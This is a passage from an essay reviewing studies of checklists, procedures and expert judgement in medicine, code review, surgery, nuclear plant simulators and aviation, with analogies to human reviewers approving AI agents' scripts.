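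The results allow a calculation like the earlier one for the invented checklist, but with measured figures. Let *u* be the share of cases whose answer is missing from the list. Average accuracy with the list is

0.75(1 − *u*) + 0.43*u* = 0.75 − 0.32*u*,

and average accuracy without it is 0.49. The two are equal when *u* = 0.26/0.32, or about 0.81. On these raw means, people with the list do better on average unless more than about 81 per cent of their cases are unlisted.

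An average gives every miss equal weight. Suppose unlisted cases are rare, at 5 per cent of the total, but missing one does more harm. In 1,000 cases, the list prevents 0.26 × 950 = 247 misses among the listed cases and adds 0.06 × 50 = 3 among the unlisted ones. The list would do more harm than good only if each unlisted miss were more than about 82 times as harmful as a listed one.

The figure of 82 is imprecise because calculating it means dividing by a loss that the researchers could hardly measure. After adjusting for difficulty, they estimated the loss at 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 0.09. If the true effect is a gain, no share of unlisted cases would make the list harmful. The choice of comparison group also matters, because students with a list also had the writing task. Comparing them with the group that had only the writing task better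 measures the effect of the list itself.

| Assumption | Gain when listed | Loss when missing | Unlisted share at which the list stops helping | Cost ratio needed if 5% are unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw means, against no list | 0.26 | 0.06 | 81% | 82 |
| Raw means, against the writing task only | 0.22 | 0.10 | 69% | 42 |
| Adjusted estimates, against no list | 0.23 | 0.03 | 88% | 146 |
| Adjusted gain, largest loss in its interval | 0.23 | 0.15 | 61% | 29 |
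| Smallest gain and largest loss in their intervals | 0.11 | 0.15 | 42% | 14 |

The list is still the better choice in the bottom row, which uses the least favourable end of both intervals, when most cases are listed and all misses are about equally bad. It would not be the better choice for an organisation that expects one case in twenty to be unlisted and thinks missing that case would be twenty times as bad as missing a listed one.

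Listed failures can do more harm than unlisted ones, though. In the invented case of the shop's database, the listed fault would have deleted every address in the table, while the unlisted one would have delayed forty deliveries. An organisation using this calculation has to estimate what share of its own failures are unlisted and how much harm they do. The share is hard to estimate because reviewers don't know about the failures they missed. The gains and losses may also differ from those in the study, which used students and typical cases of common complaints. Kämmer and colleagues caution against applying the results to experienced doctors or unusual cases.

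### Experts who check heart tracings

The Dreyfus brothers' stage model predicts that checklists will harm experts' performance most. Educational psychologists describe a similar effect, "expertise reversal", in which an aid that helps beginners makes experts perform worse. Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013), in *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, looked for this effect in 15 cardiology fellows who had been reading ECGs for 8 to 11 years.

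Each fellow first read 12 difficult ECGs in the usual way, then rechecked six of them without help and the other six with a checklist. The checklist had five items: calculate the heart rate, confirm the rhythm, consider enlarged chambers, look for signs of poor blood supply and check the intervals between waves. Without the checklist, the fellows improved eight of 89 readings and made seven worse; with it, they improved 19 of 89 and made four worse. They corrected 19.2 per cent of their errors with the checklist and 1.8 per cent without it. Rechecking took 63 seconds with the checklist and 35 seconds without it, but the fellows rated the mental effort about the same.

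Sibbald and colleagues had expected experts to do worse if they knew about the checklist before they began. When the fellows used it from the start on six new ECGs, they made 1.08 errors per tracing, compared with 1.58 in their first unaided readings. This is only weak evidence against the expected harm, because the tracings were different and the fellows always did this round last. The fellows also said they normally used some kind of checklist for about two thirds of ECGs, so the experiment partly compares using a written checklist with their usual practice of using their own.

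Kämmer's students had a list of diagnoses, whereas Sibbald's fellows had a list of places to look on an ECG, which covered most of the tracing. This difference matters for unlisted failures, because a disease that nobody had thought to list would still alter the rhythm or the intervals, where a fellow might see it. Similarly, a reviewer following the item "every command that deletes or updates records has a condition" would pass over the notes in the delivery field, but she would read them if the item told her to read whatever the script writes to each field.

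Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues tracked the eyes of 16 cardiology residents as they rechecked 12 ECGs (*Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, 2015). The residents rechecked half the ECGs with a checklist and half after simply being asked to check again. They corrected 0.27 errors per ECG with the checklist and 0.04 without it. With the checklist, their eyes came to rest 88 times instead of 52, and they looked at 65 per cent of the 12 leads (the views of the heart that make up an ECG) instead of 55 per cent.

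This checklist therefore widened the residents' attention, the reverse of what critics of protocols fear. But the residents also took longer with it, 32 seconds rather than 21, and the extra time alone might explain the benefit. The experiment was also a poor test of how people handle the parts of a case that a checklist leaves out, because this one covered the tracing so thoroughly. Sibbald and colleagues recommend such checklists only where people know the key variables in advance. They give a doctor's visit for general fatigue as an unsuitable case. An AI agent that can edit any file or field poses a similar problem, because a reviewer can't know beforehand which one will matter.

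A checklist also helps little when the person using it can no longer look at the case. Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2013) had 191 residents examine a heart disease simulator and then verify their diagnoses with a checklist. Their accuracy improved only if they could examine the simulator again. A reviewer who fills in a checklist after closing the script, or who has seen only the agent's summary of it, should expect less benefit.

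Other experiments with ECG checklists have found no benefit. In *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (2019), Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues gave 40 first-year residents and 21 cardiology fellows a checklist of relevant knowledge, a checklist of common biases, or no checklist. Neither checklist reduced errors overall, though the researchers thought novices might benefit.

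Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists and of Extent of Clinical Experience*, found no benefit from a checklist among 31 Spanish paediatricians. The paediatricians read ten children's ECGs, five of which showed conditions that can cause sudden death. Those with a ten-item checklist recognised 72.5 per cent of the dangerous tracings, and those without it recognised 79.2 per cent. The checklist group correctly cleared 83.3 per cent of the remaining tracings, and the other group cleared 79.8 per cent. Chance could account for both differences.

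Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist may not make up for missing knowledge, and that it may cause false alarms by restricting a doctor's focus to its items. Their figures don't support the concern about false alarms, since paediatricians with the checklist raised slightly fewer of them. The checklist named four of the five dangerous conditions but omitted frequent premature heartbeats. The main comparison pools all five, so it doesn't test how the checklist affects detection of an unlisted problem.

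It is still unclear whether experience changes the effect of a checklist. AHRQ notes that novices gained more than experts in some studies. In one, 44 clinicians of varying experience all found and fixed mistakes with an ECG checklist, and the novices fixed the most. Experts may gain less because they have fewer errors to correct. These results fit the Dreyfus brothers' view that lists suit beginners, but they contradict the stronger prediction that lists make experts worse, at least during an experiment.

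### Family doctors with real patients

Simulated cases leave out much of what makes diagnosis hard, such as the patient's own account and the pressure of other patients waiting. A randomised trial in Iowa involved 100 real patients and 14 doctors from an emergency department and a same-day clinic. Seven of the doctors worked as usual. The other seven examined the patient, stated their diagnosis, and then read aloud a list of possible causes of the patient's main symptom. The lists held 22 diagnoses on average and took 80 seconds to read. A month later, the researchers used medical records and phone calls to check whether the first diagnosis had been right.

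Doctors with the lists had a mean error rate of 11.2 per cent, against 17.8 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few doctors. The researchers calculated that a conclusive trial would need 230 patients in each group. Emergency doctors appeared to benefit more, with error rates of 19.1 per cent with the lists and 45.0 per cent without, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and it was between three doctors and two.

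The records of individual consultations are more informative. After reading the list, the doctors considered 6.5 diagnoses on average, up from 4.3. Only one doctor changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one. That doctor had blamed a patient's swollen legs on kidney failure, but stopped two of the patient's drugs after seeing medication on the list. The swelling then went away. No doctor changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one, and only one ordered an extra test.

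One correction among 53 patients lowers the error rate by about two percentage points, so reading the lists can't explain most of the nearly seven-point gap. The researchers thought doctors may have considered the case more carefully because they knew they would soon have to read out a list. If so, the benefit came from expecting a check, and a reviewer might get it from any check after her own verdict.

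When participants saw the list may explain some of the difference between these results and Kämmer's. The Iowa doctors formed a view before they saw it, as Sibbald's fellows did in their main comparison. Kämmer's students had the list from the start, and they are the only group here whose accuracy appeared to fall when a list left out the correct answer. The studies also differed in their participants, tasks and lists, so only an experiment that varied the timing alone could show whether it matters.

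Checklists may also be harmful in easy cases. AHRQ describes a study by Shimizu and colleagues in which medical students either gave their three most likely diagnoses from intuition or used a checklist. In easy cases, the students were less accurate with a checklist. In difficult cases, a list of possible diagnoses helped them, but a list of general debiasing questions did not. Reviewers usually can't tell in advance whether a case is easy, so an organisation can't simply reserve checklists for difficult cases.

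### Questions that apply to any case

Process checklists should in theory be the better guide to novel failures, but the evidence for them is poor. In a randomised trial that AHRQ summarises, doctors who answered four questions under the acronym SLOW, such as "what if the opposite is true?", diagnosed written cases no more accurately than doctors who did not. Most other studies of process checklists also found no significant effect. Kämmer's writing task was also a process instruction, and students who had it without a list scored 0.53 against 0.49. That difference could be due to chance.

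Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017), in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, studied 88 final-year medical students in Malaysia. About half of them attended a two-hour tutorial on the TWED checklist. Doctors use it to consider threats to life or limb, what else might be wrong, the evidence, and whether their mood or surroundings are affecting the decision. Two weeks later, all the students took a 30-minute test of ten cases. They judged how a new piece of information changed the value of a possible step, such as a scan, and scored marks for agreeing with a panel of ten emergency physicians.

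The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, with medians of 18.65 and 18.15 out of 30. When Chew and colleagues split the test in half, the students with the checklist did better on the first five cases (9.15 against 8.18 out of 15) but no better on the last five. Some of these students said they had spent too long on the early cases and had to rush the rest. The researchers split the test to look for an explanation, so the result needs repeating. But reviewers with a queue of permission prompts are under similar pressure, and they may give a checklist the thought it needs only at the start of the queue.

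Process questions may help people judge their own reliability even when they don't improve accuracy. In the Netherlands, 42 first-year residents in general practice read nine ECGs without a checklist and again a week later with either a content checklist or a set of process questions meant to reduce bias. Their accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.63, which could be chance. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely the second time, and the match seemed best among those with the process questions. This conflicts with Kämmer's finding that lists made students more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The residents' closer match may be an effect of practice, because no group reread the ECGs without a checklist.

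All these studies used diseases that doctors already knew. A process question such as "what else might be wrong?" can prompt participants to search, but it won't lead them to a condition they have never learned about. To find a novel failure, a reviewer would have to notice that something does not fit any known fault, and then investigate it. None of these tests awarded marks for that, so their poor results are weaker evidence about novel failures than about known ones, whether or not the checklist includes them.

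### Programmers and nurses

Of these tasks, code review is the most similar to checking an AI agent's work, apart from the experiments with interfaces built for that purpose. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) describes an experiment in which 20 computer science students inspected a program with seeded defects, half using a checklist and half using their own approach. The groups did not differ significantly in the defects they found, the time they took or the false alarms they raised. With ten students in each group, only a large difference would have been statistically significant.

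For *Less is More* (2022), researchers asked 150 developers to review a code change that contained security vulnerabilities. Some had no special instructions, some had instructions to focus on security, and others also had a security checklist. Developers with the instruction were about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability as those without it. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the vulnerabilities in the code.

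This result is a problem for advocates of both checklists and unaided judgement. If the developers already knew what a vulnerability looks like, they needed only a reason to look for one, and the checklist added nothing. But developers who were not told to look for vulnerabilities missed many of them, and that instruction itself directs attention to one class of fault. A fuller test would also count the ordinary bugs that developers miss while looking for security problems.

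Giving chemotherapy is a more mechanical task. In a simulated ward, nurses detected 55 per cent of errors with a new checklist of explicit steps and 38 per cent with an older checklist. The researchers concluded that explicit steps help people find specific errors during long mechanical sequences. They left open how to help someone switch from mechanical steps to abstract problem-solving. A reviewer has to make that switch when every item passes but the script still looks odd.

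Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital under rules that often required a second nurse to check. The second nurse nearly always did the check, but seldom independently, usually because she already knew the first nurse's answer. These primed checks took 6.4 minutes on average and were no better at reducing errors than a single nurse's check. A reviewer who reads an AI agent's explanation before checking its work is in much the same position as the second nurse.

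### Surgical checklists in hospitals

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams used it before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. Some items are plain checks, such as confirming the patient's identity or counting the sponges. Others ask the team to introduce themselves and to talk through critical or unexpected steps. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

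Urbach and colleagues (2014) found a much smaller effect in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase, so the data are consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving of deaths.

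Several differences between the studies could explain this. The eight hospitals had volunteered for a project in which researchers trained the staff and tracked the results, while Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist under public pressure and reported their own compliance. Patients in the eight hospitals also died or had complications more often to begin with, which left more room for improvement. Neither study had a control group of hospitals, so other changes over the same months could have added to the effect or hidden it.

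A 2014 column on KevinMD, a medical commentary website, offers another explanation for a surgical checklist study's disappointing results. Its author thinks the surgeons were already vigilant and used unwritten checklists built up through experience, so a standard one had little to add. This is an opinion, but it fits the cardiology fellows who already used a checklist of their own for most ECGs. The author also rejects the excuse that staff used the checklist badly. Researchers judge a drug by its results in everyone prescribed it, including those who forget to take it, and he would judge a checklist the same way.

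Many implementation researchers would object that a checklist is only one part of the treatment. Patient Safety Learning (2015) summarises the view that success depends on cultural and organisational change as well as the list, and that local conditions can strengthen or undermine the results. On this view, the eight hospitals tested a list with training and support, while Ontario tested one with much less of either.

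Deaths and complications have many causes, and neither study separates those that the checklist addresses from the rest. The totals still limit how much overall harm the checklist could have done. If it had distracted Ontario's surgical teams from unlisted dangers badly enough to outweigh its benefits, deaths should have risen, and the interval allows at most a small rise. This applies to a short checklist that leaves the surgeon in charge for the rest of the operation. Flight and control-room crews are in a different situation when they have to follow a procedure that does not fit the emergency.

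### A gorilla in a lung scan

Experts with a free hand can fail to notice something strange, though critics of checklists sometimes assume they would notice it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at its location.

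Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to another task. A reviewer's eyes can rest on "hold until merged" without her taking it in, so an experimenter who records only where people look could wrongly conclude that they were paying attention to what they looked at.

Expertise may have helped a little. Four of the radiologists saw the gorilla, while none of 25 people without medical training saw it when they did the same task. The radiologists also found far more of the nodules, so their skill helped much more with what they were looking for than with something no radiologist expects to find in a lung.

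The radiologists had no written checklist, but they were told to look for nodules, which may have narrowed their attention as a one-item list would. The experiment therefore can't show how many would have missed the gorilla if they had been asked only to report anything unusual. Still, most of these experts missed it without a checklist, so when a reviewer using one misses a strange fault, the checklist may not be the cause.

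## Simulator studies and accident reports where the procedure did not fit

Most of the people in those experiments could treat a checklist as an aid, but nuclear operators have less freedom. When a reactor shuts down in an emergency, they must follow the emergency procedures step by step. Airlines likewise drill pilots in set responses to particular failures. Researchers have put such crews in simulators and given them emergencies that the procedures or drills did not fully cover. The results help show whether people who work under strict procedures can still reason when the procedures do not fit, and whether they act on their conclusions.

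### Two hidden leaks

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) filmed operators in training simulators at two nuclear power plants for *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Up to 11 crews at each plant faced two emergencies, which gave 38 cases to analyse. In a full crew of five, a supervising operator reads the procedure and directs the work, two operators handle the controls, and a shift supervisor and a technical adviser support them. Instructors ran the scenarios during regular training and asked the crews to use everything they would use in a real event. The researchers then searched the recordings for remarks and actions that the procedure did not call for.

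The study used scenarios designed to make crews work out causes and plan actions for themselves, so it can show what crews do in such situations but not how often they occur in real plants.

Each plant ran one scenario in which water from the high-pressure reactor coolant system leaked into a low-pressure system called residual heat removal. A relief valve sent the escaping water into a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. The early alarms therefore looked like those of a simpler leak inside the building, and the emergency procedures led crews to the instructions for that leak.

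At Plant 1, a pipe in the low-pressure system then burst in a neighbouring building. A separate procedure covered this kind of leak, but no step led the crews to it. The only relevant step they had was to "try and identify and isolate the leakage". All 11 crews got out the plant's piping diagrams, three went back through the printed list of alarms, and four looked up the separate procedure on their own initiative. Eight crews ended with a specific, plausible explanation for all the symptoms. Two believed there were two unrelated leaks, and one knew only that something was wrong in the low-pressure system.

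Whether a crew found the problem early depended largely on whether it noticed one alarm. Five crews noticed it among the many that sounded as the reactor shut down. All five then checked the low-pressure system's gauges, and four of them identified the problem early. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four identified the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker in the neighbouring building, phoned with the answer or a strong hint. Roth and colleagues point out that early detection might let a crew isolate a real leak before the pipe burst. All the crews used the same procedure, so the difference in who noticed the alarm did not come from the procedure. Part of it came from the simulator, which sounded the alarm up to 30 seconds before the shutdown in some runs and less than 10 seconds before it in others.

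The other two crews had neither the alarm nor the phone call. One asked what could have filled the tank that burst, suspected a line from the coolant pumps, and closed it as a test, but the pressure kept falling. The supervising operator then asked what had appeared first on the alarm printout, and the answer led them to the low-pressure system. The other crew never located the problem.

Working in a group helped crews correct mistakes. Five crews began with implausible explanations, and three later found a better one. Each time, the better explanation came from someone other than the person who had proposed the first. A reviewer who works alone when approving an agent's script has no colleague to suggest a better explanation.

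Plant 2's scenario was harder. The leak spread through a heat exchanger into another cooling system, and the researchers had switched off the alarm that helped crews at Plant 1. The plant's procedures included a step leading to the right leak procedure, but crews could take it only if radiation had already appeared in the neighbouring building. The researchers timed the radiation to appear later. They excluded two crews in which several members knew the scenario. Of the nine crews they analysed, only one met the condition for switching to the leak procedure.

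All nine crews nevertheless found the trouble in the low-pressure system. Five had become suspicious because pressure and humidity inside containment were lower than they expected, given how fast the reactor was losing pressure. Klein's account of expertise predicts this kind of suspicion, prompted by the absence of an expected sign. The second leak was harder to find. By the end, five crews had traced it to the heat exchanger, though an instructor had told one of those five the answer.

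Crews also needed to know what individual steps were for. One step asked whether the pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing". At Plant 1, six crews reached this step when the pressure was falling, and a literal answer would have sent them back to the start of the procedure. Five answered that the pressure was stable. They knew the step was meant to detect a broken steam generator, and that the pressure was falling because they were cooling the plant. Their training and the background documents supported this reading, so they were applying the procedure as its writers intended. In Hatano and Inagaki's terms, they were using the understanding that separates an adaptive expert from a routine one.

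Engineers had foreseen these leaks and written instructions for them, but the crews could not reach those instructions by following the steps in front of them, so in practice the leaks were unlisted failures.

In each of the study's four scenarios, at least one crew, or about one in ten, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. We can't easily tell whether the procedures contributed, because every crew used them. An earlier and much smaller comparison, which Roth and colleagues also describe, suggests that procedures may have contributed by taking up the crews' attention. A computer program that simulated an operator's reasoning detected disturbances sooner than crews of two training instructors. The instructors also reasoned about causes, but mainly when the procedure left them time. Only one crew faced each event, so the comparison is a reason to investigate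 this effect but not evidence that it is common. The result also fits the Dreyfus model's prediction that protocols are most likely to do harm when they fill all of a person's time.

The 1994 crews also had unusual advantages. They knew their plant, had its diagrams to hand and had practised emergencies together. Their success does not show that a less experienced reviewer would reason as well about an unfamiliar system.

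### Discretion that most crews overlooked

The other pair of scenarios is the best evidence here on the authority route, in which people fail to act because they do not think they are entitled to. The crews lost feedwater to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. While they followed the procedure for that problem, a relief valve on the reactor side began to leak, although its indicator showed it was closed. The procedure gave no help with the valve, but most crews worked out that it was leaking.

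At Plant 1, the feedwater never came back. An early step had required crews to block the automatic start of safety injection, which pumps emergency water into the reactor, so they had to start it manually if they needed it. The only guidance was a caution that a manual start "may be required if conditions degrade". Conditions degraded until a steam bubble formed in the reactor vessel. According to Roth and colleagues, most crews did not recognise that the decision was theirs, and few showed signs of weighing its advantages and disadvantages. Most waited until the plant reached a criterion for which the procedure gave more explicit guidance.

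Waiting was not clearly wrong, because although safety injection would have countered the leak, it could also have delayed the return of feedwater and made the crew more likely to need a less desirable way of cooling the reactor. The more worrying finding is that so few crews seem to have considered the choice.

This result does not show that the crews felt forbidden to act. They may have read the caution and forgotten it. Some may have considered starting the system but not said so. The researchers relied on what crews said aloud and assumed that they had not thought of anything they did not mention. Interviewing the crews privately afterwards, or giving half of them a caution that explicitly left the decision to the crew, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

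The leak at Plant 1 offers more direct evidence, because there the crews had already named the action they wanted to take. Ten of the 11 crews considered closing a valve that might stop water from flowing into the low-pressure system. Their decisions were as follows:

| Decision | Crews | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the valve at once | 6 | One noted that the pumps were off and another that they could reopen the valve. A third obtained approval from the shift supervisor and the manager on call. The rest gave no reason. |
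| Delayed | 4 | Three lacked explicit guidance in the procedure. One first wanted to check that the backup equipment worked. |
| Did not consider it | 1 | – |

Three crews thought of closing the valve but held back because no step in their procedure called for it. All three closed it later, one of them after finding the action in the separate leak procedure. Their delay was also partly prudent, since closing the valve would take part of an emergency cooling system out of service.

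Similarly, seven crews mentioned that another set of valves might be open and causing the leak, but only two had anyone check. Most dismissed the idea because the valves were supposed to be closed and without power. The valves were closed in the simulation, so the crews lost nothing, but if one had been open, most crews would have missed a chance to stop the leak. Lack of authority does not explain this, because anyone could have made the call. Like the developers who assumed that their agent's plan matched its work, the crews trusted a description of the system without testing it.

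Crews at Plant 2 departed from written steps when following them would plainly have done harm. After the crews restored the feedwater, the rules required them to return to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have cut the feedwater off again. Most crews recognised this and skipped those steps. The background document for the procedures had already described the problem and stated that operators would need to use judgement.

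The crews' discretion also led to mistakes. Some of the steps they chose not to follow called for safety injection, and whether they were right to skip them depended on why the reactor was losing pressure. Two crews attributed the pressure loss to cooling they had started themselves and decided against injection, although the relief valve was leaking. Like Meehl's clinicians who found too many "broken leg" exceptions, they had an explanation that fitted what they saw but was wrong.

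These scenarios suggest that people find it easier to reject a harmful instruction than to notice an optional power. Crews at Plant 2 could see that a step would undo their work, while nothing reminded crews at Plant 1 of a caution they had read earlier. The comparison is loose, because the plants, crews and faults all differed. But if an organisation wants reviewers to refuse a script on grounds outside the checklist, a sentence in the instructions may not be enough. The form could ask, next to the checklist items, whether there are other grounds for refusal, so that reviewers have to answer each time.

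### Three views of what procedures are for

Roth and colleagues compare three views of emergency procedures, one of which is that they should give detailed guidance for every contingency. On that view, the remedy for the trouble at Plant 1 is to add a step that leads to the right leak procedure, as newer industry guidelines had done by the time of the study. But Plant 2's procedures already contained such a step, and eight of its nine crews could not use it. Six reached it before the radiation appeared, and two had moved to a different procedure before reaching it.

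A complete list of faults would therefore not be enough. The writers would also have to allow for the order in which symptoms appear, and five symptoms can appear in 120 orders. A checklist for AI agents would have the same problem if the answers to its items depended on when the reviewer looked. A backup that was up to date when she ticked the first item may be out of date by the time the script runs.

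Many clumsy steps can reasonably be defended on the grounds that procedures are not meant to be optimal. A crew that follows them may take a longer route than a crew that understands the fault, which is acceptable if both reach safety in time. This defence does not cover what happened to two crews at Plant 2, who kept cycling between two procedures with no written way out. They recognised the loop and looked for a way to leave it, which required thinking about where the steps were taking them.

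The remaining view is that operators handle unanticipated situations by working out what is happening and planning a response. Roth and colleagues conclude that their results and evidence from real incidents support this view. However, the crews followed the procedures as well as reasoning for themselves. Most kept working through the steps while they searched for the leak, because they urgently needed to reach the instructions for cooling the plant and lowering its pressure. The researchers found that doing both at once was among the hardest parts of the leak scenarios.

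If operators need to reason even when they have procedures, they need to be taught how. Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues (1994), in *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making*, observe that the industry's training had traditionally concentrated on mastering formal procedures. Their main concern was severe accidents, in which the reactor core overheats beyond what its designers planned for and the written guidance may be less detailed. They reviewed 19 training techniques to find what the effective ones had in common. In these, trainees take an active part in realistic tasks, judge their own performance against a model of skilled performance, and get help at first so that they can eventually manage the whole task.

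### Rehearsed emergencies that arrive as a surprise

Pilots can have trouble with a failure they have practised handling many times if it comes unexpectedly. A NASA psychologist and two airline pilots tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, using emergencies from their regular training. Each emergency came once in the familiar form and once as a surprise. The pilots responded well to the familiar form, but their responses to the surprises were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot.

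These were listed failures, and the pilots had shown that they knew what to do. In a predictable drill, pilots practise responding to an emergency but not recognising which one has begun, because they already know what is coming. Rasmussen's theory implies the same weakness. But all the pilots had trained similarly, so the experiment does not show that predictable training caused the difficulty. Surprise might make an emergency harder however people had trained.

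Researchers in the Netherlands tested the effect of training directly by giving 20 airline pilots about 30 minutes of practice in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type that most of them had flown little. All the pilots flew 14 short runs with the same kinds of engine and rudder failure. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail, and practised each kind of failure in a block with many exact repeats. The other ten practised the failures in mixed order, with varied timing and other details. They were told only that something would go wrong, and learned what it was after the first run of each pair.

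All the pilots then made a flight from a different airport in which the right engine gradually lost power, the left one faltered briefly, and the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, they had to realise that flying slowly with uneven power would make them lose control of the aircraft's roll. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight with predictable practice, four lost control in the air and four came down off the runway.

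That is a large difference for half an hour of practice, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. The pilots with varied practice had taken longer to identify failures during training, so a manager judging by immediate results might have thought their training was worse. Three of them had briefly lost control of the roll while practising, which may have taught them something extra, but the difference remained statistically significant when they were excluded.

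The benefit was limited to failures that worked in a similar way. In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator slowly became inaccurate, a fault unrelated to anything in the practice. The pilots with varied practice identified it in 118 seconds on average and the others in 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven power affects an aircraft rather than a general skill in dealing with surprises. But with only ten people per group, the test could have missed a modest general benefit.

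None of the pilots in this experiment used a checklist, so it compares ways of practising rather than comparing procedures with discretion. It is relevant to the practice route because a reviewer who reads only the lines on her checklist gets less varied practice. But the pilots were tested on the same day they practised, so nobody knows how long the advantage would have lasted.

### A four-step procedure for surprise

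Instead of varying the practice, an airline could teach pilots a procedure for the moment of surprise itself. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested one with four steps that spell COOL:

1. Calm down: take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
2. Observe: call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing.
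3. Outline: decide what does and does not make sense, and state a likely cause.
4. Lead: state a plan and carry it out.

This is a process checklist. Checklists of this kind did poorly in the medical experiments, where someone had already recognised that there was a problem for the doctors and students to diagnose. Pilots in this experiment had to notice a problem, keep the aircraft under control and choose what to do next.

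Twelve airline pilots learned and practised the procedure, while 12 others practised the same scenarios without it. All 24 then flew alone through four emergencies: a flap stuck on one side, cargo that broke loose, a bird strike that set off a false stall warning, and an unreliable airspeed reading. Landman and colleagues had decided which actions were sound responses, and they counted how many of these each pilot took.

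| Mean share of sound responses | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| Identifying the fault | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Later decisions | 59.6% | 34.4% |

The procedure improved the pilots' later decisions but worsened their immediate handling of the aircraft, and both differences were statistically significant. The instructors had emphasised that flying the aircraft always came first, and the pilots had agreed. Yet when the cargo shifted and the nose pitched up violently, five of the eight pilots with usable recordings began calling out their instruments before bringing the nose back down. One took a deep breath and started reading out figures while the aircraft was stalling.

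The pilots may have been unusually keen to use the procedure because they knew the experiment was about it. Even so, an instruction to put flying first did not prevent the mistake. Landman and colleagues suggest adding a first step such as "Fly" and giving pilots more practice in recognising when to begin the procedure. Some pilots thought four steps were too many for a real emergency and proposed dropping the last two.

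Of the four emergencies, the shifting cargo is the most relevant to novel failures because it is the only one not covered in pilot training. None of the 24 pilots identified the cause. But five of the 11 pilots with the procedure flew higher than instructed to give themselves a safety margin, compared with one of 11 without it. Nine of 11 with the procedure and seven of 11 without it kept the nose from pitching up dangerously again when they lowered the flaps. The numbers are small and the researchers did not test these differences separately, but the results suggest that people can respond sensibly to a failure they don't understand. Similarly, a reviewer who reads "hold until merged" in the shop's delivery field can withhold approval without knowing about the parcel-scheduling agent.

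The procedure would probably be less of a disadvantage for that reviewer than for a pilot, because an aircraft keeps moving while the pilot takes a breath, but a script awaiting approval doesn't run until someone answers the prompt. A reviewer who has to stop an agent already at work would be closer to the pilot's position.

### Two accidents

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), describes how the crew landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

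The airline had a three-part checklist for the failure of both engines, but it was designed for use at a much greater height. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus SAS A320-214* puts the highest point of the flight at about 3,060 feet. The first officer began the first part of the checklist, but the pilots never completed the list. Both realised that they were flying below the best speed for restarting the engines and were too low to gain speed by diving.

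Pilots and engineers knew that birds could stop engines, but they had not written a procedure for losing both engines so near the ground. The NTSB noted that most bird strikes happen within 500 feet of the ground, while this one happened at 2,700 feet.

The first officer worked through the checklist while the captain flew and decided where to land, though people often say the crew simply abandoned it and improvised. The captain also started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. The NTSB found that this improved the outcome because it kept the aircraft's automatic stall protection working. It also found that the river offered the best chance of survival. But the captain had difficulty keeping to his intended speed on the final approach, which contributed to a fast descent at touchdown.

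The division of labour may have mattered as much as the captain's judgement. One pilot could try a procedure that might still work while the other prepared for it to fail. A reviewer working alone would have to do one and then the other.

Afterwards, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for the loss of both engines at low altitude and that operators adopt it. The equivalent in AI review is adding a previously unlisted failure to the protocol. The new engine checklist should help the next crew in the same position, but it will also rest on assumptions about height, speed and time.

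In the crash of Northwest Airlines Flight 255, the written procedure did cover the fault. On 16 August 1987, the MD-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats still retracted. These movable surfaces give a wing extra lift at low speed, and without them extended the plane could not climb properly. It crashed just beyond the runway, killing 156 people. The crew had not carried out the taxi checklist, which included checking the flaps. An automatic warning should also have alerted them, but it had no electrical power.

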